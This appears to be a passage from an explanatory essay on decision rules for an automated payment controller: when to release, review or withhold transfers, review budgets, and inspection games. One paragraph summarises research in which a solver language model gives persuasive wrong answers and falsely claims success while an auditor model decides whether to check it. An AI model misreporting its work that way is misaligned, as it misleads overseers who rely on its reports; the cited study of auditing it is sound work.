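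The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the general form of this argument. People always choose something, so an observer can treat whatever they choose as at least weakly preferred, and their behavior never shows whether they were indifferent or had no preference. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replies that the two attitudes differ even when they lead to the same choice, because only an indifferent person has judged the options to be equally good.

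Being indifferent between two options and finding them hard to compare can also lead to different behavior. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes preferences that are insensitive to "mild sweetening", meaning that a person has no preference between A and B and still has none after a small improvement to either. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) gives Ruth Chang's example of someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy. A slightly higher salary in one career would decide the matter if this person were exactly indifferent, but it usually won't if the two careers are hard to compare.

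Suppose the clerk's fee falls from $2 to $1.90. If the company's managers had been indifferent between review and abstaining, they should now prefer review. If they were not indifferent but had no preference, they may still choose either. They might send a transfer to the clerk for $2 on Monday and withhold an identical one on Tuesday, when review costs $1.90. No fixed trade-off can explain both choices, so an observer can sometimes tell the two attitudes apart after all. A defender of the argument could still say that the managers changed their minds overnight.

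But the Monday and Tuesday choices also look like poor management, because the company bought a check and then refused the same check at a lower price. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody accepts that people with incomplete preferences are open to *money pumps*, which are series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave someone worse off. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a series of choices.

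A controller makes thousands of these choices, and if it considers each transfer separately, it can follow a worse policy than necessary without ever making an impermissible choice. Suppose it has 2,000 transfers at p = 0.95 and another 2,000 at p = 0.94. At the prices the managers accept, both review and abstaining are permissible for all of them. If the controller reviews only the transfers at 0.94 and abstains on the rest, the clerk will deliver 1,786 genuine payments and 12 fraudulent ones. If it reviews only those at 0.95, the clerk will deliver 1,805 genuine payments and 10 fraudulent ones for the same total fee. The second policy is better whatever the prices are, because it results in fewer delays, fewer exposures and more money.

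Comparing these totals assumes that only the number of delayed suppliers matters, not which ones they are. Hare's puzzle tests a similar assumption. In Francis and Gustafsson's version, a coin toss will make you a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. You can switch to a toss that makes you a poet on heads and a lawyer on tails, with an extra dollar of salary either way. Whichever way the coin lands, you won't prefer your new career to the one you would have had, which seems to permit you to refuse. But switching gives you the same chances of each career with more money. Francis and Gustafsson argue that you should switch, because the reasons of fulfilment balance out and the financial reasons favor the extra dollar. Using the set of utility functions gives the same answer, since switching raises the average under every function. Francis and Gustafsson also doubt that incomplete preferences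 are rational.

A single fixed trade-off can never lead to the worse policy in the example, so the argument from choice gives the managers a good reason to adopt a price for an exposure, or at least to choose a policy for all transfers together. It doesn't show that they already have an implicit price.

### When the probability is a range

Suppose again that G = 1, L = 100 and there are no unpriced harms, but two fraud models disagree about a transfer. One gives p = 0.90 and the other gives 0.999. If the company is willing to weight the models, it can use the weighted average as a single probability, because each action's expected utility is linear in p. Equal weights give 0.9495, where review is best. If the company has no basis for choosing weights, it can instead treat every p from 0.90 to 0.999 as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a state of belief as a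 committee whose members each have an exact probability.

This range extends past both ends of the review window, so each action is best at some probability in the range. The philosopher Isaac Levi called an action *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the range, so all three actions are E-admissible here. The statistician Peter Walley used a weaker test, *maximality*, which excludes an action only if a single other action beats it at every probability in the range. The *worst-case rule* (Γ-maximin) picks the action whose lowest expected utility over the range is highest. These lowest values are −9.10 for release and −0.35 for review, both at p = 0.90, and 0 for abstaining, so the rule picks abstaining.

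| Range of p | E-admissible | Maximal | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.999 | All three | All three | Abstain |
| 0.94 to 0.999 | Release, review | Release, review | Review |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | Review | Review | Review |

Every E-admissible action is also maximal, so *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) saves work by finding the maximal actions first and then testing only those for E-admissibility. The two tests give different results if the clerk charges $9, which is above the $8.42 ceiling. Review is then not the best action at any p, so it isn't E-admissible. But it is still maximal for p between 0.90 and 0.999, because it beats release at the bottom of that range (−1.05 against −9.10) and abstaining at the top (0.04 against 0).

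E-admissibility is the better test here. Suppose the company releases one transfer in ten at random and withholds the rest. This policy is worth −0.91 at p = 0.90 and 0.09 at p = 0.999, more than the $9 review in both cases. Because each option's value is linear in p, the random policy is also better at every p in between. Troffaes makes the same objection to maximality, using a mixture of two of the coin bets that beats a third. If the menu includes all such mixtures, the two tests agree, at least when the range of p includes its endpoints.

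*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) shows that the worst-case rule can pick an action that is never best. Suppose one bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability is known only to be between 0.25 and 0.75. Whatever the probability is, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so the sure 0.4 is never best. But either bet's expected value could be as low as 0.25, so the worst-case rule picks the sure 0.4.

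In the controller's problem, the worst-case rule always picks an E-admissible action, meaning one that is best for at least one value of p in the range. The expected utilities of release and review both rise with p, and that of abstaining stays at 0, so the lowest p is the worst case for every action. The rule therefore picks the action that is best at that p. To follow the rule, a designer only has to replace p with its lower limit.

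But nothing above that limit affects the rule's choice. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) notes that the rule usually selects a single option however uncertain the probabilities are, and that critics find it too conservative. If the range is from 0.93 to 0.999, the rule still selects abstaining, because review would lose 0.0165 units (about 17 cents) on average at p = 0.93. By abstaining, the company avoids that loss but gives up an expected gain from review of up to 0.74 units ($7.40).

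Like unpriced harms, ranges of probability can cause trouble over a series of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Adam Elga's example of two bets on a coin whose bias is unknown. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet's expected value could be anything from −10 to 15, so refusing either one seems permissible. Yet someone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga concluded that rational people should have exact probabilities. The encyclopedia replies that a range might still correctly describe what someone believes, even if no good decision rule existed for ranges. A company can accept that reply and still make its controller evaluate the two bets together.

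### With no probability at all

If the company has no information about p, the range is from 0 to 1. The classical rules for this case use only the payoffs, which are easiest to compare if the reviewer is perfect. *Maximin* picks the action whose worst payoff is highest. *Maximax* picks the action whose best payoff is highest. *Minimax regret* picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an action's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state.

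| Action | Output right | Output wrong | Worst payoff | Best payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | −100 | −100 | **1** | 100 |
| Review | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | **0.2** |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 |

So the best action is to abstain under maximin, release under maximax, and review under minimax regret. Review is never best in hindsight, as in Jackson's case of the doctor and the three drugs, but its regret is always just the fee. The three rules give different answers even though p is the only unknown, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one rule to another.

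If the clerk is fallible, we can use the average payoff of review in each state, which is 0.75 if the output is right and −10.2 if it is wrong. The largest regret from review is then 10.2, and abstaining is the best action under minimax regret. With these stakes and this fee, review is the best action under that rule only if the clerk catches more than 99.2% of frauds.

Minimax regret can also change its choice when the company removes an action that the rule would never have picked. Suppose the clerk catches 99.3% of frauds, so that review averages −0.9 if the output is wrong. With all three actions available, the largest regret is 0.9 for review and 1 for abstaining, so the rule picks review. If the company bans unreviewed release, withholding a right payment means missing the 0.75 from review instead of the 1 from release. The largest regret from abstaining then falls to 0.75, and the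 rule picks abstaining. Under expected utility, removing an action that would not have been picked never changes the choice, because each action's value depends only on its own outcomes.

Few companies are this ignorant, because they can learn something from past invoices about how many are fraudulent. Taking the full range literally would also prevent the controller from learning, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *belief inertia*. If every probability from 0 to 1 is possible before some evidence arrives, every one is still possible after applying Bayes' theorem, unless the evidence is conclusive. A strong sign that an invoice is genuine raises each probability between 0 and 1, but the range stays the same. The company has to exclude the most extreme starting probabilities before evidence can narrow the range.

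### When the menu is infinite

With three actions, none of these rules ever leaves the controller with nothing to choose. An infinite menu can. Suppose the clerk can always check a transfer again. Each check catches half of the frauds that remain and never blocks a genuine payment. The first check costs $1, and each further one costs half as much as the one before. At p = 0.95, review with n checks is worth

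0.75 − 4.8/2ⁿ.

The value is 0.60 after five checks and 0.745 after ten. Another check always improves it, so no number of checks is best. It approaches 0.75, the value of a perfect clerk for a $2 fee, but never reaches it.

According to Troffaes, a best action exists if the set of available gains is non-empty and *compact*, which for a set of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its own limits. Any non-empty finite set meets this condition. The values in the example are bounded, but they approach 0.75 without including it. If the company could also hire the perfect clerk for $2, the menu would include that limit and have a best action. In some other menus, the gains have no upper bound, so not even an approximately best action exists.

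An infinite menu need not be compact to have a best action. Suppose every check costs 20 cents. The seventh check prevents an expected loss of 39 cents and the eighth only 19.5 cents, so the company should stop after seven. Lijo's reviewers also had a best time to stop, although they could search for as long as they liked. For a menu to have no best action, the checks must get cheaper as fast as they become less useful, or there must be a deadline that the clerk may approach but not reach.

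In practice, the missing maximum isn't much of a problem. The company can decide how large a gain it is willing to forgo and stop when all the remaining checks together could add no more than that. After ten checks, the remaining ones are worth less than five cents in total.

### Choosing from several permissible actions

The controller needs one instruction even when several actions are permissible. The simplest is a default, such as "review if review is permissible, and otherwise abstain". The default should choose only among permissible actions. For example, a rule to abstain whenever the fraud models disagree would be a mistake for a range of 0.94 to 0.999, because review is better than abstaining at every p in that range. Using the same default for all transfers also doesn't guarantee a good policy when transfers compete for the same clerk's time, since the clerk might check the 2,000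 worse transfers and leave the better ones.

The company can instead apply a further criterion to the permissible actions. According to Schervish and colleagues, Levi's own theory does this, using E-admissibility first and then considerations such as security, which favors the action with the best worst case. For the range from 0.90 to 0.999, that action is abstaining. The company could also choose the action with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best action. Over this range, abstaining can be up to 0.90 units worse than the best action, release up to 9.10 and review up to 0.35, so this criterion selects review, even with the fallible clerk. This criterion is probably better for ordinary invoices, because the company can absorb an average loss of $3.50. A company that couldn't survive one fraudulent payment would have more reason to choose security.

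More precise inputs can remove the need for either. By the previous section's counts, 43 similar transfers without a fraud are enough to rule out abstaining. If 1% of such transfers are fraudulent, there is a 65% chance that 43 in a row are all legitimate. Deciding between review and release takes a much longer run without a fraud, but the clerk can review transfers in the meantime.

Whether more information will help depends on why the comparison is incomplete. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* explains the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between *tentative* incompleteness, where someone hasn't yet compared two options, and *assertive* incompleteness, where they deny that the options can be compared. Disagreement between two fraud models is tentative, and labelled transfers can reduce it. The managers' disagreement over exposed customer lists may be tentative too, if they don't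 know what fraudsters do with the lists. If they know that and still deny that an exposure can be compared with delayed wages, more data won't settle the choice between review and abstaining, and they will have to choose a default.

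## What changes when outputs compete for reviewers or people respond to the rule?

So far, we have assumed that the clerk has time to check every transfer worth checking and that the controller's rule doesn't affect how many transfers are wrong. Both assumptions may be false in a busy office. If the clerk can check only some of these transfers, each check takes time that another transfer needed. And if the people who submit invoices learn which ones the clerk checks, they may take less care over the rest.

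### The price of a scarce review

Let v be the gain from reviewing an output, which is the expected utility of review minus that of the better alternative, release or abstaining. The fee c is already subtracted. With unlimited time, the controller reviews every output with a positive v. Now suppose it can review at most B outputs. It chooses x, a number from 0 to 1, as the chance of reviewing each output, and wants to make the sum of xv as large as possible while the sum of x stays at or below B. Putting a price λ on each review turns this into maximizing

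the sum of x(v − λ), plus λB.

The last term is fixed, so the controller can again decide one output at a time, reviewing it if v is above λ. This is the original rule with a fee of c + λ instead of c. If demand at the ordinary fee fits within B, λ is zero. Otherwise λ must rise until demand falls to B. At that point λ is the *scarcity price*, the gain the company would get from one more review, which economists call the *shadow price*.

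Suppose the company has 1,000 transfers a day and the clerk can check 200. G is 1 throughout. The last class in the table contains forms that let a supplier withdraw money from the company's account, so releasing a wrong one loses the company 1,000 units.

| Class | Number | p | L | Best action without review | Gain from review (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing supplier | 500 | 0.999 | 100 | Release | −0.16 |
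| Occasional supplier | 200 | 0.996 | 100 | Release | 0.11 |
| New supplier | 150 | 0.99 | 100 | Abstain | 0.64 |
| Changed account number | 100 | 0.95 | 100 | Abstain | 0.20 |
| Withdrawal form | 50 | 0.98 | 1,000 | Abstain | −1.27 |

At the ordinary fee, 450 transfers are worth reviewing. The clerk should check all 150 from new suppliers and 50 of the 100 with changed account numbers. The scarcity price is therefore the gain, after the fee, from reviewing one more changed account number, which is 0.2025 units. Adding the fee brings the full price of a review to 0.4025 units, or about $4. At that price, the company releases payments to occasional suppliers unchecked.

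This plan gains 106 units a day compared with doing no reviews. A manager who sent the riskiest transfers for review first would choose all the withdrawal forms, all the changed account numbers and 50 new suppliers, whether "riskiest" meant the highest chance of error or the highest expected loss from release. That plan loses 11 units a day. The company should withhold the withdrawal forms because they are so dangerous and the clerk would miss one bad form in ten.

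When reviewers are scarce, the review window narrows at both ends. With L = 100, a price of 0.4025 shrinks it from 0.9315–0.9972 to 0.95–0.995. The price can't rise without limit, because as long as withholding costs only the discount, no check by this clerk is worth more than $8.50, however many transfers are waiting.

Lonkar allows the limit to be either a share of documents or a number of reviewer-hours. When the limit is in hours, the controller should compare gains per minute of review. Suppose a new supplier took ten minutes to check and a changed account number took two, for the same fee. The controller should then send changed account numbers to review first, because they would gain 0.10 units a minute, against 0.06 for new suppliers. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) gives the general score, v − λw + ν, where w is how much of the budget a case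 uses. The bonus ν applies when there is also a minimum number of cases to treat, such as a number of reviews required by a regulator.

Abstaining can also use up limited staff time. In *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of when language models should answer, each unnecessary refusal sends the user to customer support, which has limited capacity. Lei and colleagues prove that such a limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each unnecessary refusal, and set the penalty at twice the gain from a right answer. With L = 100, the model should answer an answerable question when p is at least 98/101, or 0.970, compared with 0.990 without the penalty. A shortage of support staff therefore lowers the probability needed for release, as a shortage of reviewers does.

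### Two thresholds under a review budget

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) directly choose the two ends of a program's review window, subject to a review budget. They assume calibrated probabilities and a perfect reviewer. If the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, reviewing an output with probability p raises the chance of a correct decision by the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the program should send the reviewer the outputs with probabilities closest to 0.5.

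That advice depends on giving both mistakes the same weight. With the invoice's stakes, a review is worth most at 0.990, where releasing and abstaining are equally good, so a company that reviewed the transfers closest to 0.5 would use its clerk's time on transfers it should withhold. Muric and Minton leave unequal weights to later work. Their main formula also counts only the correct outputs that get through, which amounts to setting L to zero, so accepting everything without review would maximize it.

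Their simulations show diminishing returns from a larger review budget, as the scarcity price implies, because the most valuable reviews come first. On their own record-matching system, they estimate that reviewing fewer than 3% of cases gives an F1 score (a combined measure of missed matches and false ones) above 0.985. They had no correct answers to compare with, so this estimate assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated.

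### Why the best policy may have to randomize

In the example, the clerk can check 50 of the 100 transfers with changed account numbers, and the controller gives all 100 the same p. Any fixed threshold on p sends the clerk either all of them, which is 50 too many, or none, which leaves the clerk idle for a quarter of the day. The best policy sends each transfer with probability 1/2, or picks exactly 50 at random if the limit is strict.

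Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that when a program must accept at least a given share of cases, it is optimal to accept every case whose expected loss is below a threshold, reject every case above it, and accept those exactly at the threshold with whatever probability meets the requirement. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) reaches a similar result for a limit on abstentions, and notes that randomization is unnecessary when abstaining on every case beyond the threshold exactly reaches the limit. Randomization is also unnecessary if p varies continuously.

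Under a review budget, the controller can pick any of the tied outputs to review, as long as it reviews the right share of them. Reviewing the first 50 to arrive would work as well as choosing at random, until suppliers noticed that account numbers went unchecked in the afternoon and took advantage of it.

### Queues, and what reviews teach

A daily limit is a simplification, because work can wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose doubtful answers join a queue for an expert. Sending one more answer costs the expert's fee plus the expected increase in later costs from a longer queue. The model should answer by itself when its accuracy is at least 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of sending the answer and L is the cost of an error. This is the same threshold as the perfect clerk's, except that c changes with the backlog.

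Suppose a check takes two minutes and each minute of waiting costs one cent. A transfer that joins behind 99 others waits about 200 minutes, which adds $2 to the $2 fee. With a perfect clerk, the probability at which release and review are equally good falls from 0.998 to 0.996. If more transfers keep arriving, reviewing this one costs even more, because it makes them wait longer too.

Saketos and colleagues also drop the assumption that the system's accuracy is known. The system has to estimate it from cases the expert has finished, since nobody reports whether the answers it released were right. If an early estimate for one type of question is too high by chance, the system may stop sending those questions to the expert and never correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautiously low estimate of accuracy, which sends more cases to review at first. This works because their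 system can only release or review. A controller that can also abstain might respond to a low estimate by withholding the output, which would give it no new information about its accuracy.

Reviewers can also save time by checking only part of an output. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rate about 3,400 conference papers on ten aspects, then replaced some of its ratings with human ones. The combined ratings predicted the papers' final scores about as well with 20% to 30% of the human ratings as with all of them. The most useful human ratings were for aspects that were important to the final score and hard to infer from the model's ratings. By the same reasoning, a clerk with 30 seconds to check an invoice should look at the account number before the date.

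### When carelessness depends on checking

Now suppose a purchasing officer should confirm each account number before submitting an invoice. An officer who skips this gains s, but loses b if the clerk catches the resulting fault. The clerk loses e by checking the invoice and L if a fault passes. In this simple version, skipping the confirmation always causes a fault and checking always finds it. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*.

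If s is less than b and e is less than L, no pair of fixed choices is stable:

- If the officer is careful and the clerk looks, the clerk could save e by not looking.
- If the officer is careful and the clerk doesn't look, the officer could save s by being careless.
- If the officer is careless and the clerk doesn't look, the clerk could avoid losing L by paying e.
- If the officer is careless and the clerk looks, the officer could avoid a net loss of b − s by being careful.

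In equilibrium, each therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. If the clerk looks with probability q, the officer gains s − qb by being careless, which is zero when q = s/b. If the officer is careless with probability x, the clerk expects to lose xL by not looking and e by looking. The two losses are equal when x = e/L.

If s is 0.1 units ($1 of the officer's time) and b is 2 units (a $20 bonus), the clerk looks at 5% of invoices. With e = 0.2 and L = 100, the officer is careless with 0.2% of them, so p is 0.998. Release ties with a perfect review at this value, because the clerk's condition, e = xL, is the earlier equation c = (1 − p)L with e for c and x for 1 − p. An exact tie was a coincidence in the single-output problem, where p was given, but in the game the two people's responses make it the only possible equilibrium. If faults were rarer, looking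 wouldn't be worth the clerk's time, and the officer could safely be careless. If faults were more common, the clerk would always look, and the officer would take care.

A larger penalty therefore doesn't reduce carelessness. Doubling the lost bonus halves the clerk's checking rate to 2.5% but leaves the fault rate at 0.2%. Cheaper checks do reduce carelessness, and so does a larger L, provided the clerk bears the loss. If the company loses 100 units from a missed fraud but the clerk only has to sit through an awkward meeting, equivalent to a loss of perhaps 1 unit, the equilibrium fault rate is 20%. The company would then do better to withhold every transfer.

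Realistic assumptions change how often the clerk checks invoices more than they change the fault rate. If only one careless invoice in ten has a fault, the fault rate is still 0.2%, but the officer is careless 2% of the time and the clerk has to check half of all invoices. With the usual fallible clerk, the fault rate is 1 in 360, which is again the rate at which releasing an invoice is as good as reviewing it.

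*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two language models, a solver that may give persuasive wrong answers and an auditor that decides whether to check them. At equilibrium, the solver's error rate is the sum of the costs of an audit and a false alarm, divided by the sum of the reward for a catch and the cost of a false alarm. This has the same form as the fallible clerk's (c + fG)/(dL + fG). Because fixed rewards don't bring the models to a stable balance, Agarwal and colleagues kept adjusting the rewards during training, and reduced a small coding model's false claims of success by up to 52%.

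Real people may not settle at the equilibrium either. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. In smaller ones, chance eventually leaves everyone in a group doing the same thing, and crime is then more likely to disappear when penalties are high or barely above the gain from crime than when they are moderate. These results depend on people imitating each other instead of calculating the odds.

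### Committing to random checks

The company can do better by announcing a checking rate and keeping to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) shows that when an inspector commits to the same random schedule as in the equilibrium, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain.

In the invoice game, if the company commits to checking slightly more than 5% of invoices, carelessness becomes a losing choice. No faults occur, and the checks cost 0.01 units per invoice. Without the commitment, the clerk's expected loss is 0.2 units per invoice, 20 times as much. With the commitment, a larger penalty also helps, because the company can commit to fewer checks.

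The promise is hard to keep. Once the officer is careful, each check costs $2 and finds nothing, so a clerk who decides case by case will stop checking. A program that picks invoices at random will keep checking, although a manager may still be tempted to switch it off.

More checking can harm honest people without deterring any more lying. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who could qualify honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or dishonestly by inventing assets, at a cost of 0.2 plus a penalty of 2 if caught. If audits catch 5% of liars, lying has an expected cost of 0.3 and the applicant lies. If they catch 40%, the expected cost is 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. A rate just above 20% would have been enough, and anything more only adds to the number of honest people wrongly accused.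 Since applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the penalty, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare audits and harsh penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent audits and mild penalties.

### When people adapt to abstention

In *strategic classification*, people learn a program's rule and change what it sees in order to pass. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, study the case where the program can also abstain from deciding. They show that the best use of abstention never leaves the program's owner worse off, since the owner could always choose never to abstain. They also show that, if the program ranks people correctly, expecting manipulation is no reason to abstain less across the board.

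Whether abstention discourages cheating depends on how easy cheating is. In the paper's main example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, anyone above 0 deserves to pass, and people can raise their apparent score by up to K before the effort outweighs the benefit of passing. With K = 1 and no abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 cheats successfully, so the program is wrong about 25% of people. If it abstains on scores between −1 and 1, and an abstention counts as 0.3 of an error, no undeserving person can reach the passing score and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075. But deserving people with scores between 0 and 1 must then exaggerate to pass. With K = 3, abstention halves the number of undeserving people who cheat, but they exaggerate so much more that the average amount of cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

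Alkarmi and colleagues keep the passing score fixed at 0, which accounts for much of the benefit. With K = 1, a program that rejected every apparent score below 1 would make no mistakes and never need to abstain, though those who deserve to pass would still have to exaggerate. For invoices, rejecting and abstaining are the same action, so the practical lesson is to require a higher probability for release when suppliers can influence the controller's estimate.

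### Which single-output results still hold

Under a capacity limit, every formula for the review window still works with c + λ in place of c. But the best action for a transfer now depends on what else needs checking, so a threshold that is right in a quiet month will send the clerk too much work in a busy month.

When people respond to the controller's rule, the best action for a single transfer at a given p stays the same, but the rule now affects p. Past data may show that payments to long-standing suppliers are 99.9% reliable because somebody used to check them. The earlier advice never to pay for a check that can't change the decision no longer holds, because a check can be worth its fee if it makes the next invoice more reliable. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a certain score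 receives a benefit, but much harder to find when only a fixed number of people can.

In the five-class example, the controller releases 700 transfers a day without any check, so an officer risks no penalty for being careless with them. To deter carelessness, the fallible clerk would have to check about 6% of these transfers, or 42 a day, given the officer's stakes above and counting a false alarm as a lost bonus. Those checks would replace 42 reviews of changed account numbers. After allowing for the frauds the new checks would catch anyway, the switch would cost the company about 12 units a day, so it is worth making if it prevents at least one wrong transfer every eight days.
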